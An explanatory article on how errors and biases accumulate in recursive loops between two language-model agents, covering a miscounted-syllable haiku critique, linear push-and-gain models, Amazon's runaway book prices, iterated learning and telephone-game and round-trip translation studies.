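# Recursive Loops Between Two Language-Model Agents: How Drift Accumulates and How to Stop It

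## What is a loop between two language-model agents?

A loop between two language-model agents is a setup in which two AI systems take turns working on each other's output with no person in between. Each system is built on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. Developers often build such loops to improve a draft. One agent writes, the other criticizes the draft, and the first revises it. The loop can also carry a small error from one turn to the next, because each agent has only text to go on, and much of that text came from the other agent.

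Microsoft's *Termination*, a documentation page for its AutoGen toolkit, records a very small loop of this kind. Two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, share the task of writing a haiku about the weather in Paris. The writer's standing instruction is only to be a helpful assistant. The critic is instructed to give constructive feedback on every message and to respond with APPROVE once the writer has addressed it.

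The writer's first haiku opens with "Gentle rain whispers". The critic praises the imagery but says the first line has four syllables instead of the required five, and suggests "Soft rain whispers down". On its second turn, the writer returns the haiku with the suggested line. The critic then says the syllable count is right and approves the haiku. The table shows each agent's input at each call and its length in tokens (chunks of text, each about three quarters of an English word).

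| Call | Agent | Text it receives, besides its own instruction | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | The task | 30 |
| 2 | Critic | The task and the first haiku | 70 |
| 3 | Writer | The task, the first haiku and the critique | 181 |
| 4 | Critic | All of that, and the revised haiku | 234 |
| 5 | Writer | All of that, and the approval | 279 |

The critic's count was wrong. "Gentle rain whispers" already has five syllables, so the revision fixed nothing. The new line is about as good as the old one, but the false count entered the text that both agents work from. The writer acted on it, and the critic's second comment then confirmed it. Anyone who read only the last two messages would think the writer had corrected a real error.

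The run ended at a fixed message count, regardless of the critic's verdict, so the software made a fifth call, to the writer, after the critic had approved the poem. The writer returned only a thank-you note, so the last message of the run has no poem in it.

### Agents, states and cycles

An agent is a language model together with the software around it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) calls this software the scaffold. The scaffold assembles the text for each call, runs any tools and determines what happens to the reply. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it should take into account must be in the text it receives, called its context. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, which is 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, the main model in Kaplanski's experiments.

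The state of a loop is the text that the next agent sees when the scaffold calls it, which may differ from the text that the other agent sent. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) treats every message as both one side's action and part of what the other side faces next. In between, the scaffold may shorten, filter or misroute the message while every component still reports success.

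A cycle is one full pass round the loop, in which agent A acts on B's output and B then acts on A's. Software toolkits often count in other units, so the same number can mean different things. *Loop template workflow agent*, from the documentation of Google's Agent Development Kit, sets a limit of 5, meaning five passes through both agents. Microsoft's *Group Chat* also sets a limit of 5, for a slogan writer and a marketing reviewer, but it counts single turns, which allows two and a half cycles. If the writer goes first, it also goes last, and nobody reviews its final slogan. The limit of 3 in the haiku loop counted the task as a message, which left room for only one cycle before the developers resumed the run.

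In symbols, Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes a loop as

$$a_{t+1} = F(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the text after $t$ passes and $F$ is everything that happens to it in one pass. With two agents, $F(a) = B(A(a))$: agent A's prompt wraps the text and A's model produces a new one, then B does the same with the result. $F$ is not quite a function in the ordinary sense. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same text can have different successors.

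### Three update rules

Tacheny's formula leaves out how much of the earlier text is passed along with the newest text. Kaplanski makes this a separate part of the loop. At each call, the model produces an output $Y_t$ from the state $X_t$, and an update rule then builds the next state $X_{t+1}$ from both. Here $t$ counts single calls, so a cycle takes two steps. He compares three rules. The example states below use a shortened version of the haiku exchange, just after the writer's revision.

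| Update rule | Next state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | $Y_t$ alone | `Soft rain whispers down…` |
| Append | $X_t$, then $Y_t$ | `Gentle rain whispers… First line is short. Soft rain whispers down…` |
| Dialogue | $X_t$, then $Y_t$ with its speaker's label | `(writer) Gentle rain whispers… (critic) First line is short. (writer) Soft rain whispers down…` |

The haiku loop follows the dialogue rule. All three rules need a length limit, and Kaplanski's standard set-up keeps the most recent 12,000 characters. Such a limit removes the oldest text first, so a loop that was given its task at the start loses the task first, unless the scaffold pins it in place.

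ADK's example illustrates how much a replace rule can throw away. An opening agent drafts a story of one or two sentences on a set topic, by default a robot developing unexpected emotions. After that a critic and a refiner alternate. The critic's prompt holds the current draft and three criteria: at least four sentences, a clear beginning, middle and end, and at least one descriptive detail. The refiner's prompt holds the current draft and the newest critique, and its output overwrites the draft. The topic appears in neither prompt. If a revision lost the robot, nothing in these prompts would bring it back, and the story could still meet all three criteria. (From version 2.0, ADK supersedes this template in Python and Go with more flexible workflows.)

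Many loops mix the pure rules. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives pseudocode for a writer and a critic that answer questions from retrieved passages. Every call includes the question and the passages, while each new critique replaces the previous one. In this pseudocode, the writer receives the critique of its previous draft but not the draft itself. Kaplanski finds that choices like these change how stable a loop appears when he measures it.

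### Embeddings and cosine distance

Detecting drift in a loop requires measuring how much two texts differ in meaning. The usual approach starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, produces the embedding. Shrivastava's embeddings have 384 numbers each. Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin in 384-dimensional space, and the angle between two arrows indicates how much the two texts differ.

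Cosine distance turns the angle into a number:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

In two dimensions, for example, the arrows $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ both have length 1 and their dot product $u \cdot v$ is 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2. An arrow at right angles to $u$, such as $(0, 1)$, is at distance 1 from it, and the opposite arrow $(-1, 0)$ is at distance 2, the maximum. The arrow $(3, 0)$ is at distance 0 from $u$ because the distance depends only on direction.

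Now suppose that each cycle turns the arrow by 10 degrees in the same direction. The step distance, between the outputs of two successive cycles, is always $1 - \cos 10^\circ$, or about 0.015. The anchor distance, between the current output and the original text, reaches 0.5 after six cycles and 1 after nine. A monitor that measured only the step distance would show almost no movement.

Real text does not change so steadily, but small changes between versions can still leave it visibly different from the original. Tacheny had one model rewrite a sentence 50 times, with instructions to make it slightly more fluent and preserve its meaning exactly. In the original, music connected people "across cultures and generations". By the fiftieth version, this had become "across cultures and time zones", and the model had added a "profound, shared emotional experience". On a similarity scale where 1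 means identical, successive versions scored between 0.82 and 0.95, while similarity to the original settled near 0.75. The drift was therefore bounded, but this was a single run of one fairly small model with no second agent.

Tacheny's scores come from a scale fitted to human judgements of similarity. He avoids raw cosine values because many embedding models place all their vectors in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts look close. A threshold such as 0.1 therefore means little without knowing which embedding model produced the numbers. Distance also doesn't measure truth, since a correct answer and a wrong one on the same subject can be very close together.

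### Common forms

In the simplest loop, two agents take turns rewriting a text. One paraphrases, translates or summarises it, the other does the same to the result, and neither has the job of judging the text.

In a writer-critic loop, one agent writes the text and the other comments on it. *AstroReview* (2025) uses this kind of loop for telescope time proposals. After each cycle, its software compares the new draft with the previous one. The loop ends when the cosine similarity between the two drafts exceeds 0.90 and the review score has improved by less than a point, or after three cycles at most.

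Agents in a negotiation or an open conversation have no shared document. The transcript accumulates instead, and an agent's position, its role or the subject can drift. Kaplanski's two dialogue experiments are of this type, one between a curious user and a helpful agent and the other between an explorer and an expert.

In delegation, a manager agent sends a worker agent a task description, gets a report back, and writes the next description based on that report. The worker may receive only the manager's wording of the original request, and the manager may have no information about the work beyond what the worker reports.

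Not every system with several agents contains a loop. Microsoft (2025) lists sequential, concurrent and group-chat patterns for its Agent Framework, which builds on ideas from AutoGen. In a purely sequential workflow, each agent passes text only to the next, so an error can reach later agents but cannot return to earlier ones.

### Three separate failures

A loop can go wrong because its output drifts, because it never stops, or because it stops at a poor version. People tend to treat these as one problem, perhaps because a bad enough loop has all three.

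A loop can drift even if it stops when it should. ADK's story loop could end on schedule after five cycles with a well-formed story that is no longer about a robot.

A loop can also continue without drifting. Without a message limit, the haiku agents might have kept thanking each other and running up the bill while the finished poem stayed the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls failure to stop the "signature failure" of a naive loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a design guide with no experiments of its own, describes a costlier case, in which a loop with no stopping rule, no check for lack of progress and no budget keeps working on a problem it cannot solve until the money runs out. It may also take several consequential actions before anyone notices.

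Stopping at a poor version is the hardest failure to spot because it looks like success from outside. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports that models told to keep refining their reasoning changed their answers less and less while wrong answers stayed wrong, a pattern it calls "stable error". A rule that ends the loop when the text stops changing would accept such an answer. The loop may also have produced a better draft earlier, as it often did in Shrivastava's experiment.

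An iteration limit is a fixed maximum number of cycles that code enforces. It keeps a loop from running forever, but it doesn't prevent the text from drifting before the loop stops or determine which version to keep.

### Model collapse and the other circuit breakers

Model collapse is the deterioration that occurs when developers train each generation of models on text that earlier models produced. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the simplest version of this process, which repeatedly fits a model to a body of text, keeps part of the text, and has the model generate the rest. Each round of fitting changes the model, whereas a loop between two running agents changes only the state and leaves the models' weights, the numbers set by training, fixed. If the state is cleared, the next run starts with exactly the same models.

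The term "drift" can mislead because it is also used for loops that involve training. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) follows eight models through successive rounds of training on text that the group produced, and it also measures drift by cosine distance. Its results describe change across generations of training, so they don't provide an estimate of how far two fixed models would move each other's text.

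"Circuit breaker" also has two meanings. In software engineering, it is a component that cuts off a failing process before the damage spreads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the term this way for a rule that detects a stuck loop, saves its state and hands control to a person or a supervising program. For a drifting loop, the corresponding rule sits outside both agents and halts them when a measured quantity, such as anchor distance, passes a threshold. The second meaning is a 2024 training method that changes a model's weights to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful output. This method does not count cycles, measure drift or stop a loop.

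## How does a small bias grow from cycle to cycle?

Suppose two agents take turns rewriting a product description, and each makes it slightly more cheerful. How cheerful the text ends up depends on how much each cycle adds and how much of the earlier cheerfulness remains after the next rewrite. The second factor is easy to overlook but often matters more.

The simplest model of this has two constants. Let $x_t$ be a measurable property of the text after $t$ cycles, such as positivity, which sentiment software scores from −1 to 1. Then

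$$x_{t+1} = a + s\,x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The push $a$ is the amount one cycle adds to the score of a text that starts at 0. The gain $s$ is the factor by which one cycle multiplies an existing deviation. The noise comes from the random choice of tokens and can be ignored for now.

### Push and gain

The table follows a text that starts at 0 and gets a push of 0.02 per cycle, under three different gains.

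| Cycles | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 23.3 |

At a gain of 1 nothing fades, so the score rises by 0.02 every cycle. At 1.1 the earlier additions grow as well, and the growth is exponential. (A score of 23.3 is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so the model must fail well before then.) At 0.9 each cycle removes a tenth of the deviation, and the score levels off once that tenth is as large as the push. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t = x^*$ gives the level:

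$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-s} = \frac{0.02}{0.1} = 0.2.$$

After five cycles the three columns are still within 0.04 of each other, so a short test could easily fail to distinguish a loop that will level off from one that will run away.

When the gain is between 0 and 1, each cycle multiplies the remaining distance to $x^*$ by $s$. The first cycle therefore covers a share $1-s$ of the whole distance, and

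$$\text{total shift} = \frac{\text{first cycle's shift}}{1-s}.$$

From any starting point, the total drift is 10 times the first cycle's shift at a gain of 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. Testing a single cycle therefore understates the total drift, and the size of the error is unknown because the test doesn't measure the gain. Even a rough estimate of the gain may not help much, since the factor is 20 at 0.95 and 50 at 0.98.

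At higher gains, though, the shift takes more cycles to approach its total. It takes about 7 cycles to reach half of the total at a gain of 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. A loop that stops after five cycles would reach 41% of the total at 0.9 and only 5% at 0.99.

Comparing two models after only one pass can also rank them wrongly. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models. In one case, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one pass but much more toxic after nine. They use the same recurrence to estimate where such chains end up, but they treat 50 passes as a single step, so their $s$ is the share of an initial difference that remains after all 50. If the same linear relation applied at every pass, an $s$ of 0.5 would mean a gain of about 0.986 per pass.

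### Two agents in one cycle

Let agent A turn a score $x$ into $y = 0.9x + 0.08$, and let agent B turn $y$ into $x' = 0.9y + 0.02$. One full cycle is then

$$x' = 0.9(0.9x + 0.08) + 0.02 = 0.81x + 0.092.$$

The two gains multiply. The pushes add up, but A's push loses a tenth as it passes through B. From a neutral start, the score changes as follows.

| Cycle | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
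| 2 | 0.163 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| Limit | 0.516 | 0.484 |

The score would level off at 0.8 if A kept rewriting its own output, and at 0.2 if B did the same. With both agents in the loop, it ends near 0.48.

B limits the drift, and without it the score would climb to 0.8. Both agents raise the score in the first two cycles, so a test on neutral text would wrongly suggest that B makes the drift worse. By the third cycle the score has passed 0.2, and from then on B lowers it after A raises it.

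As long as both gains are between 0 and 1, the loop's level is a weighted average of the two agents' own levels, so in this model the pair can't drift further than the more biased agent would alone. That limit no longer holds when a gain exceeds 1. If one agent has a gain of 0.8 and the other 1.2, the product is 0.96 and the drift still levels off. If the second agent's gain is 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the drift keeps growing. Testing either agent separately would not show whether the drift will level off.

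### Two pricing programs with a gain above 1

In April 2011, a biologist watched a loop with a gain above 1 run on Amazon. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1.73 million.

Eisen worked out the rules by watching the prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of the two multipliers is 1.268, so each cycle raised the price by about 27% without any outside influence, and the price doubled roughly every three days.

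The model fits this case almost perfectly because the programs applied a fixed rule. On the second day, Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at the same gain give a price within $50 of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93.

These programs were not language models, and they seem only to have multiplied prices. No one involved has confirmed the rules they followed. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported that neither Amazon nor the two sellers responded to questions, and Fortune (2020) wrote only that both sellers were "apparently using automated pricing technology".

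Each rule makes sense by itself. Undercutting the rival very slightly made profnath's copy the cheapest new one. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and set its price high enough to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if anyone placed an order. He points out that neither program had a built-in sanity check. The used copies on the same page could have provided a reference price, but the new prices depended only on each other.

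On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97. CNN found the new book at $976.98 the following Monday, and Eisen thought the price was escalating again. If so, somebody had probably reset the price without changing the multipliers, and the price rose again because resetting a loop's state does not change its gain.

### What noise adds

Language-model loops don't trace such smooth curves. Suppose that each agent in the worked example also adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A's error shrinks a little as it passes through B, and the two together come to 0.067 per cycle. These errors carry over from cycle to cycle just as the push does, but they partly cancel. With $\sigma$ for the error per cycle, the scores of many separate runs end up scattered around 0.48 with a standard deviation of

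$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-s^2}} = \frac{0.067}{\sqrt{1-0.81^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

After one cycle the average shift is 0.092, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one run in twelve shifts in the opposite direction, so a single run provides little information. After many cycles the average shift is more than four standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

At a gain of 1, noise alone causes drift because the errors never fade. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of cycles, even when the push is zero. At a gain above 1, the loop amplifies its early errors. If the push is small enough, random errors can determine the direction of drift, so two identical loops may drift in opposite directions.

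Noise can also look like a force that pulls the loop back to a stable level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models moved from a reference in short conversations. One task, for example, ran for eight turns and required a model to keep to strict rules of format and tone while new instructions increasingly conflicted with them. Their measure $D$ compares the model's probabilities for each token with those of GPT-4.1. They fitted

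$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise},$$

in which the gain is $1 + b$ and the level is $-a/b$. Divergence stayed within a band and every fitted $b$ was negative, which they interpret as a restoring force.

But if $D$ has no memory and varies at random around a fixed level, a high value will usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted line will then have $b$ near −1 and explain about half of the variance in the changes. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without goal reminders, the fit gave $b = -1.049$ and explained 49%. The experiments are decent evidence against runaway drift over a few turns, but much weaker evidence that anything pulls the model back. They could also easily miss a slow drift beneath the noise.

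The fits with reminders are even harder to interpret. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, which Dongre and colleagues present as a sign of control. But the fitted $b$ was −2.444, which means a gain of −1.444. With that gain, deviations would change sign and grow every turn, so the loop would never settle at 17.6. For the 70B model, the estimated level rose slightly.

### Chains of learners

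So far the push and the gain are just numbers. A theory from the study of language evolution offers one account of where they might come from. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner receives sentences from the previous one, infers which language produced them, and produces new sentences for the next. Every learner starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives to each language before receiving any sentences. It then updates the prior by Bayes' rule, so that the probability of language $h$ after data $d$ is

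$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

The main result is that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to the prior probability of that language, regardless of what the first learner heard.

The result holds only under several conditions. All learners must have the same prior and the same way of learning, and must know how each language generates sentences. Each must infer its language only from the previous learner's output. Each must also choose a language by sampling, so that it chooses a language with a 30% probability after the update 30% of the time. The chain must be able to get from any language to any other, and must not be restricted to returning to a language at fixed intervals.

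The proof is short. Suppose that the previous learner's language already follows the prior. Its sentences then have the overall probability $P(d)$, and the next learner chooses $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $h$ add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself. The chain is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on the current one. By a standard theorem, such a chain approaches its self-reproducing distribution from any start if it meets the last condition. Intuitively, this happens because the prior has an effect at every link, while the original sentences are only a single piece of evidence.

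A stripped-down version with two languages leads back to the linear model. Let the prior give the first language a probability of 0.6, and let each learner hear one sentence, which points to the right language 90% of the time. Working through Bayes' rule, the probability $p$ that a learner speaks the first language follows

$$p_{t+1} = 0.222 + 0.631\,p_t,$$

which levels off at 0.6. A chain that starts with the second language gets to 0.54 after five learners. If the sentence is right 99% of the time, the gain rises to 0.959 and the chain has only reached 0.11 by then, but it still levels off at 0.6. More faithful copying delays the drift without changing where it ends.

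This result depends on sampling. Griffiths and Kalish show that when learners always choose the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. In the example with 90% reliability, such learners would choose whichever language the sentence favored, and the first language would end up with a share of 0.5, erasing the effect of the 60:40 prior. At 55% reliability, the same prior would outweigh any single sentence, and every learner would choose the first language.

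If this applied to language models, with the habits from training as the prior, a loop would end in the kind of text its models tend to produce, regardless of what the original said. Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid this assumption and describe attraction as a fixed point of a measured property, partly because they doubt that models have priors in the way people do. They also mention researchers who do use the Bayesian framework, including Zhu and Griffiths, who used chains of this kind in a 2024 paper to elicit a model's priors.

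Even if models have something like priors, a typical two-agent loop breaks the theory's conditions. A writer and a critic have different instructions, so they can hardly share a prior. Under an append or dialogue rule, the original text affects every call, at least until the length limit removes it. An agent that searches documents or runs tests gets new evidence each cycle. Common sampling settings favour likely tokens, so they fall between pure sampling and always choosing the most likely token. Probably only the intuition behind the theory carries over, which is that an influence present in every cycle can outweigh one present only at the start.

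### Contraction mappings

The linear model with a gain between 0 and 1 forgets where it started. Mathematicians have a general condition that ensures this. A map $F$ is a contraction if there is a constant $\lambda < 1$ such that

$$d(F(u), F(v)) \le \lambda\, d(u, v)$$

for every pair $u$ and $v$, where $d$ is a distance. Each application brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Under mild technical conditions, Banach's fixed-point theorem then says that exactly one point stays where it is and that repeated application leads there from everywhere. If agents A and B were both contractions, the loop would be one too, with a constant no larger than $\lambda_A \lambda_B$.

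No theorem establishes that a language-model loop is a contraction. The inequality has to hold for every pair of texts, and Tacheny notes that nobody can verify bounds of this kind for prompt-driven transformations. Counterexamples also seem likely, since two drafts that differ only in the word "not" may get opposite critiques and end up further apart than they began. Random sampling violates the inequality more directly, because the same draft can lead to two different outputs. The right-hand side is then zero and the left-hand side is not, so any guarantee would have to be about probabilities.

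Cosine distance causes trouble as well. Banach's theorem requires a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the earlier example of an arrow that turns by 10 degrees per cycle, six steps of 0.015 add up to only 0.09, while the direct distance is 0.5. (The angle itself would meet the requirement.)

Some papers assume contraction without proving it. Dongre and colleagues derive a bound in which the distance from the stable level shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ each turn, but they assume that such a factor exists. Their stated conditions, bounded noise and a drift term that moves in one direction as divergence grows, don't guarantee it. A term that adds half of the current divergence every turn satisfies both conditions and gives a gain of 1.5, so divergence grows. They describe the bound as interpretive and don't claim a universal proof. Shrivastava withdrew a contraction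 claim.

A weaker guarantee holds for some loops that follow the replace rule. If texts have a length limit, only finitely many are possible. If every text also has some chance of following every other, the loop is a Markov chain that converges, so the probabilities of its outputs approach a fixed distribution. This guarantee isn't much use, because convergence could take longer than anyone will ever run the loop, and the distribution could favour terrible texts. Many developers also use top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens and so removes the guarantee.

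In practice, researchers have to run a loop to find out whether it contracts. When Tacheny had the model from his rewriting loop repeatedly negate a text, the output kept changing instead of settling. Whether a loop contracts therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Where the straight line fails

The linear model produces lasting alternation only when the gain is exactly −1. Between −1 and 0, the score overshoots and swings back, but the swings die out. Below −1, they grow without limit. Yet *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lasting alternation when models paraphrased a text again and again. Each version was more similar to the one from two passes earlier than to the one just before it. The pattern persisted even when the researchers switched among four models.

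In a two-agent loop, a monitor that compared the outputs of successive cycles would report that the text had settled, even though it was still changing from each message to the next.

The model also allows only one stable level, but a real loop may have several. Perez and colleagues saw the positivity scores of two Llama 3 models split into two groups over their chains. A straight line fitted to such data can be badly misleading. Suppose texts start evenly spread between −1 and 1, and those that start above zero all end at 0.5 while those that start below zero all end at −0.5. A line fitted to the starting and final scores has a slope of 0.75 and passes through zero, so the formula puts the attractor at 0, where no text ended up.

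Thresholds cause a different kind of failure because the push and the gain change partway through. If a writer adds 0.02 of positivity per cycle and a critic flags only scores above 0.4, the score rises steadily for the first 20 cycles, as if the gain were 1 and the drift had no limit. The drift may stop once the critic starts flagging the scores.

A loop that was stable while both agents could see the original task may begin to drift when it starts to lose that task. Under Kaplanski's limit of 12,000 characters, this happens after about ten cycles if the loop appends outputs of 600 characters each. Measurements from the first five cycles would not predict this drift.

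## What happens to a text that models keep rewriting for each other?

In the telephone game, players whisper a message from one to the next, and the last version often has little in common with the first. Researchers play it with language models by having one call rewrite a text, the next call rewrite the result, and so on. These chains follow the replace rule, so if all agents run the same model under the same instruction, fifty agents that rewrite the text once each are equivalent to two agents that take 25 turns each.

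### Fifty rewrites in a row

Perez and colleagues ran these chains with six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain had one of three tasks. In "rephrase", the model had to reword the text without changing its meaning. In "take inspiration", it had to write an original text inspired by the one it received. In "continue", it had to carry on where the text stopped and output only the new part.

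The chains started from 20 texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each combination of text, model and task had five chains of 50 rewrites, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. After every rewrite, software scored the text for toxicity (the probability that it is rude or disrespectful), positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length in characters.

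One of the comments was a furious reply to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It ended by calling that person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rewrites by GPT-3.5, the rephrase chain had turned it into a calm note ending a friendship over an accusation of dishonesty and disrespectful comments about Vietnam. The take-inspiration chain produced an essay on authentic relationships, and the continue chain produced a eulogy telling a dear friend to rest easy.

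All three endings are less toxic than the original, so a developer who tracked only toxicity would see an improvement. But a reader could work out the complaint only from the rephrased version, and even that version omits the remarks the writer was complaining about.

### Estimating an attractor

To find out where such chains are heading, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against the score of its starting text and fitted a straight line:

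$$\text{score after 50 rewrites} = I + s \times \text{initial score}.$$

The line is flat and $s$ is 0 if the final scores don't depend on the initial scores, while $s$ is 1 if every text keeps its score. They call $1-s$ the strength of the attractor and place the attractor at $I/(1-s)$, as in the linear model.

Suppose the fit for positivity gives $I = 0.35$ and $s = 0.30$. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.7. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 would end at 0.17, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 would end at 0.62. The gap between them would shrink from 1.5 to 0.45.

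If the change were spread evenly over the 50 rewrites, this slope would mean a gain of about 0.976 per rewrite, or about 0.953 per two-agent cycle. After ten rewrites, or five cycles, 79% of the initial difference between the two texts would remain. A strong attractor on this measure could therefore be hard to notice in a loop of only five cycles.

Real chains don't always change at such an even rate. Toxicity scores, for example, collapsed very quickly into a narrow peak near 0. A per-step gain calculated from the fiftieth rewrite would badly understate how fast that happened.

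All 72 combinations of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, which is the condition for the fitted line to have an attractor. Some of this pull may come from how the researchers chose the starting texts. They deliberately included texts with extreme scores to cover the whole range. If an abstract has the highest difficulty score in its dataset, some of that score probably comes from accidents of wording that even a faithful paraphrase would change. Its score would tend to fall towards the average, and the fitted slope would be below 1 without any real loss of meaning.

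As a check, the researchers estimated the attractors again from only the first ten rewrites and compared these estimates with the scores after 50. The scores had generally moved towards the predicted positions, though the researchers judged this by eye. This is decent evidence that the direction of drift can be predicted from early rewrites, but weaker evidence that its exact endpoint can be.

### Which tasks and properties drift most

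The differences between tasks are harder to dismiss, since all tasks began with the same texts. The table estimates how much stronger one attractor was than another, using a statistical model that also accounts for the other factors. Each range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that under the model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying within it.

| Comparison | Difference in strength |
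|---|---|
| Continue over rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue over take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration over rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity over length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity over positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |

The three tasks differ in more than how much freedom they give the model. A continuation doesn't have to repeat anything from the text before it, so the original subject can disappear within a few calls. Perez and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with Llama3-8B in which only one phrase of the prompt changed. The model had to write a text inspired by the one it received while making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. Prompts that allowed larger changes again led to stronger attractors for toxicity, positivity and difficulty, but not for length. Perez and colleagues suggest that the model applied "minor" and "radical"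 to the text's meaning, so neither word restricted its length.

The open tasks also ended with more positive text. Their positivity attractors were between 0.1 and 0.5 higher than the rephrase task's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The toxicity reversal between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B comes from a single starting text in the take-inspiration task, so it doesn't show how often a one-step test picks the wrong model. Comparing whole distributions gives more general support. For most models and properties, the distribution of scores moved further and further from that of the first rewrite as rewriting continued. This was more common in the open tasks than in rephrasing.

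Some chains also changed abruptly. In a continue chain about making Chinese chess accessible to people with disabilities, Mistral-7B went from 12 hashtags in one text to 283 in the next. By the forty-fifth text, the output was almost entirely hashtags with short descriptions. The researchers removed such hashtags before their main analysis, so the published attractors describe the smoother part of the model's behaviour. Measuring the first dozen texts and assuming a constant gain would not have predicted the jump in hashtags.

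### A hundred translations there and back

A loop can preserve a text's tone and length while losing its content. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by having models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Each iteration counts as one cycle in this report because it used one call to translate out of English and one to translate back.

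In one example, Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated a news item through Thai. The number 50,000 remained after all 100 iterations, but hardly anything else did.

| Iteration | Who or what | What happened | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | Fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend | Value of the car it wrecked, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry driver | Fined after a stone slab fell from his vehicle | Maximum value of the damaged car, in pounds |
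| 10 | A bus | Fined after a large rock came loose from it | The fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A bus | Compensated after a rock struck it | The compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car | Compensated after a rock collided with it | The compensation, in dollars |

By the fiftieth iteration, the party at fault had become the victim. Each version is a plausible news item, so an agent that saw only the latest one would have no reason to suspect a problem. Comparing the numbers in the first and last versions would also have missed the change, because 50,000 appears in both.

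The main experiment used 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles from 2024, each 100 to 200 words long. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each translated every document through six languages. Mohamed and colleagues measured the loss with FActScore, which splits a generated text into short factual claims and has another model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each claim against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports. In its standard form, it covers only the claims that remain in the text, so a loop that dropped half of the facts could still score well.

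The next table gives the average rate at which this score fell for the news articles.

| Language between English and English | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates are useful for comparing languages but not for calculating the total loss. A loss of 0.038 in each of 100 iterations would add up to 3.8, but the score only runs from 0 to 1. The reported standard errors are also about half as large as the rates, so small differences in the table mean little.

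The large differences appear in all three datasets. With either model, Thai led to a loss roughly five times as fast as French on the news articles, and it was also the worst of the six languages on the book summaries and film scripts. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being trained on less text in some of these languages, and partly to some languages not using the Latin alphabet. The first explanation fits better, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but did slightly worse than Chinese with Mistral-7B.

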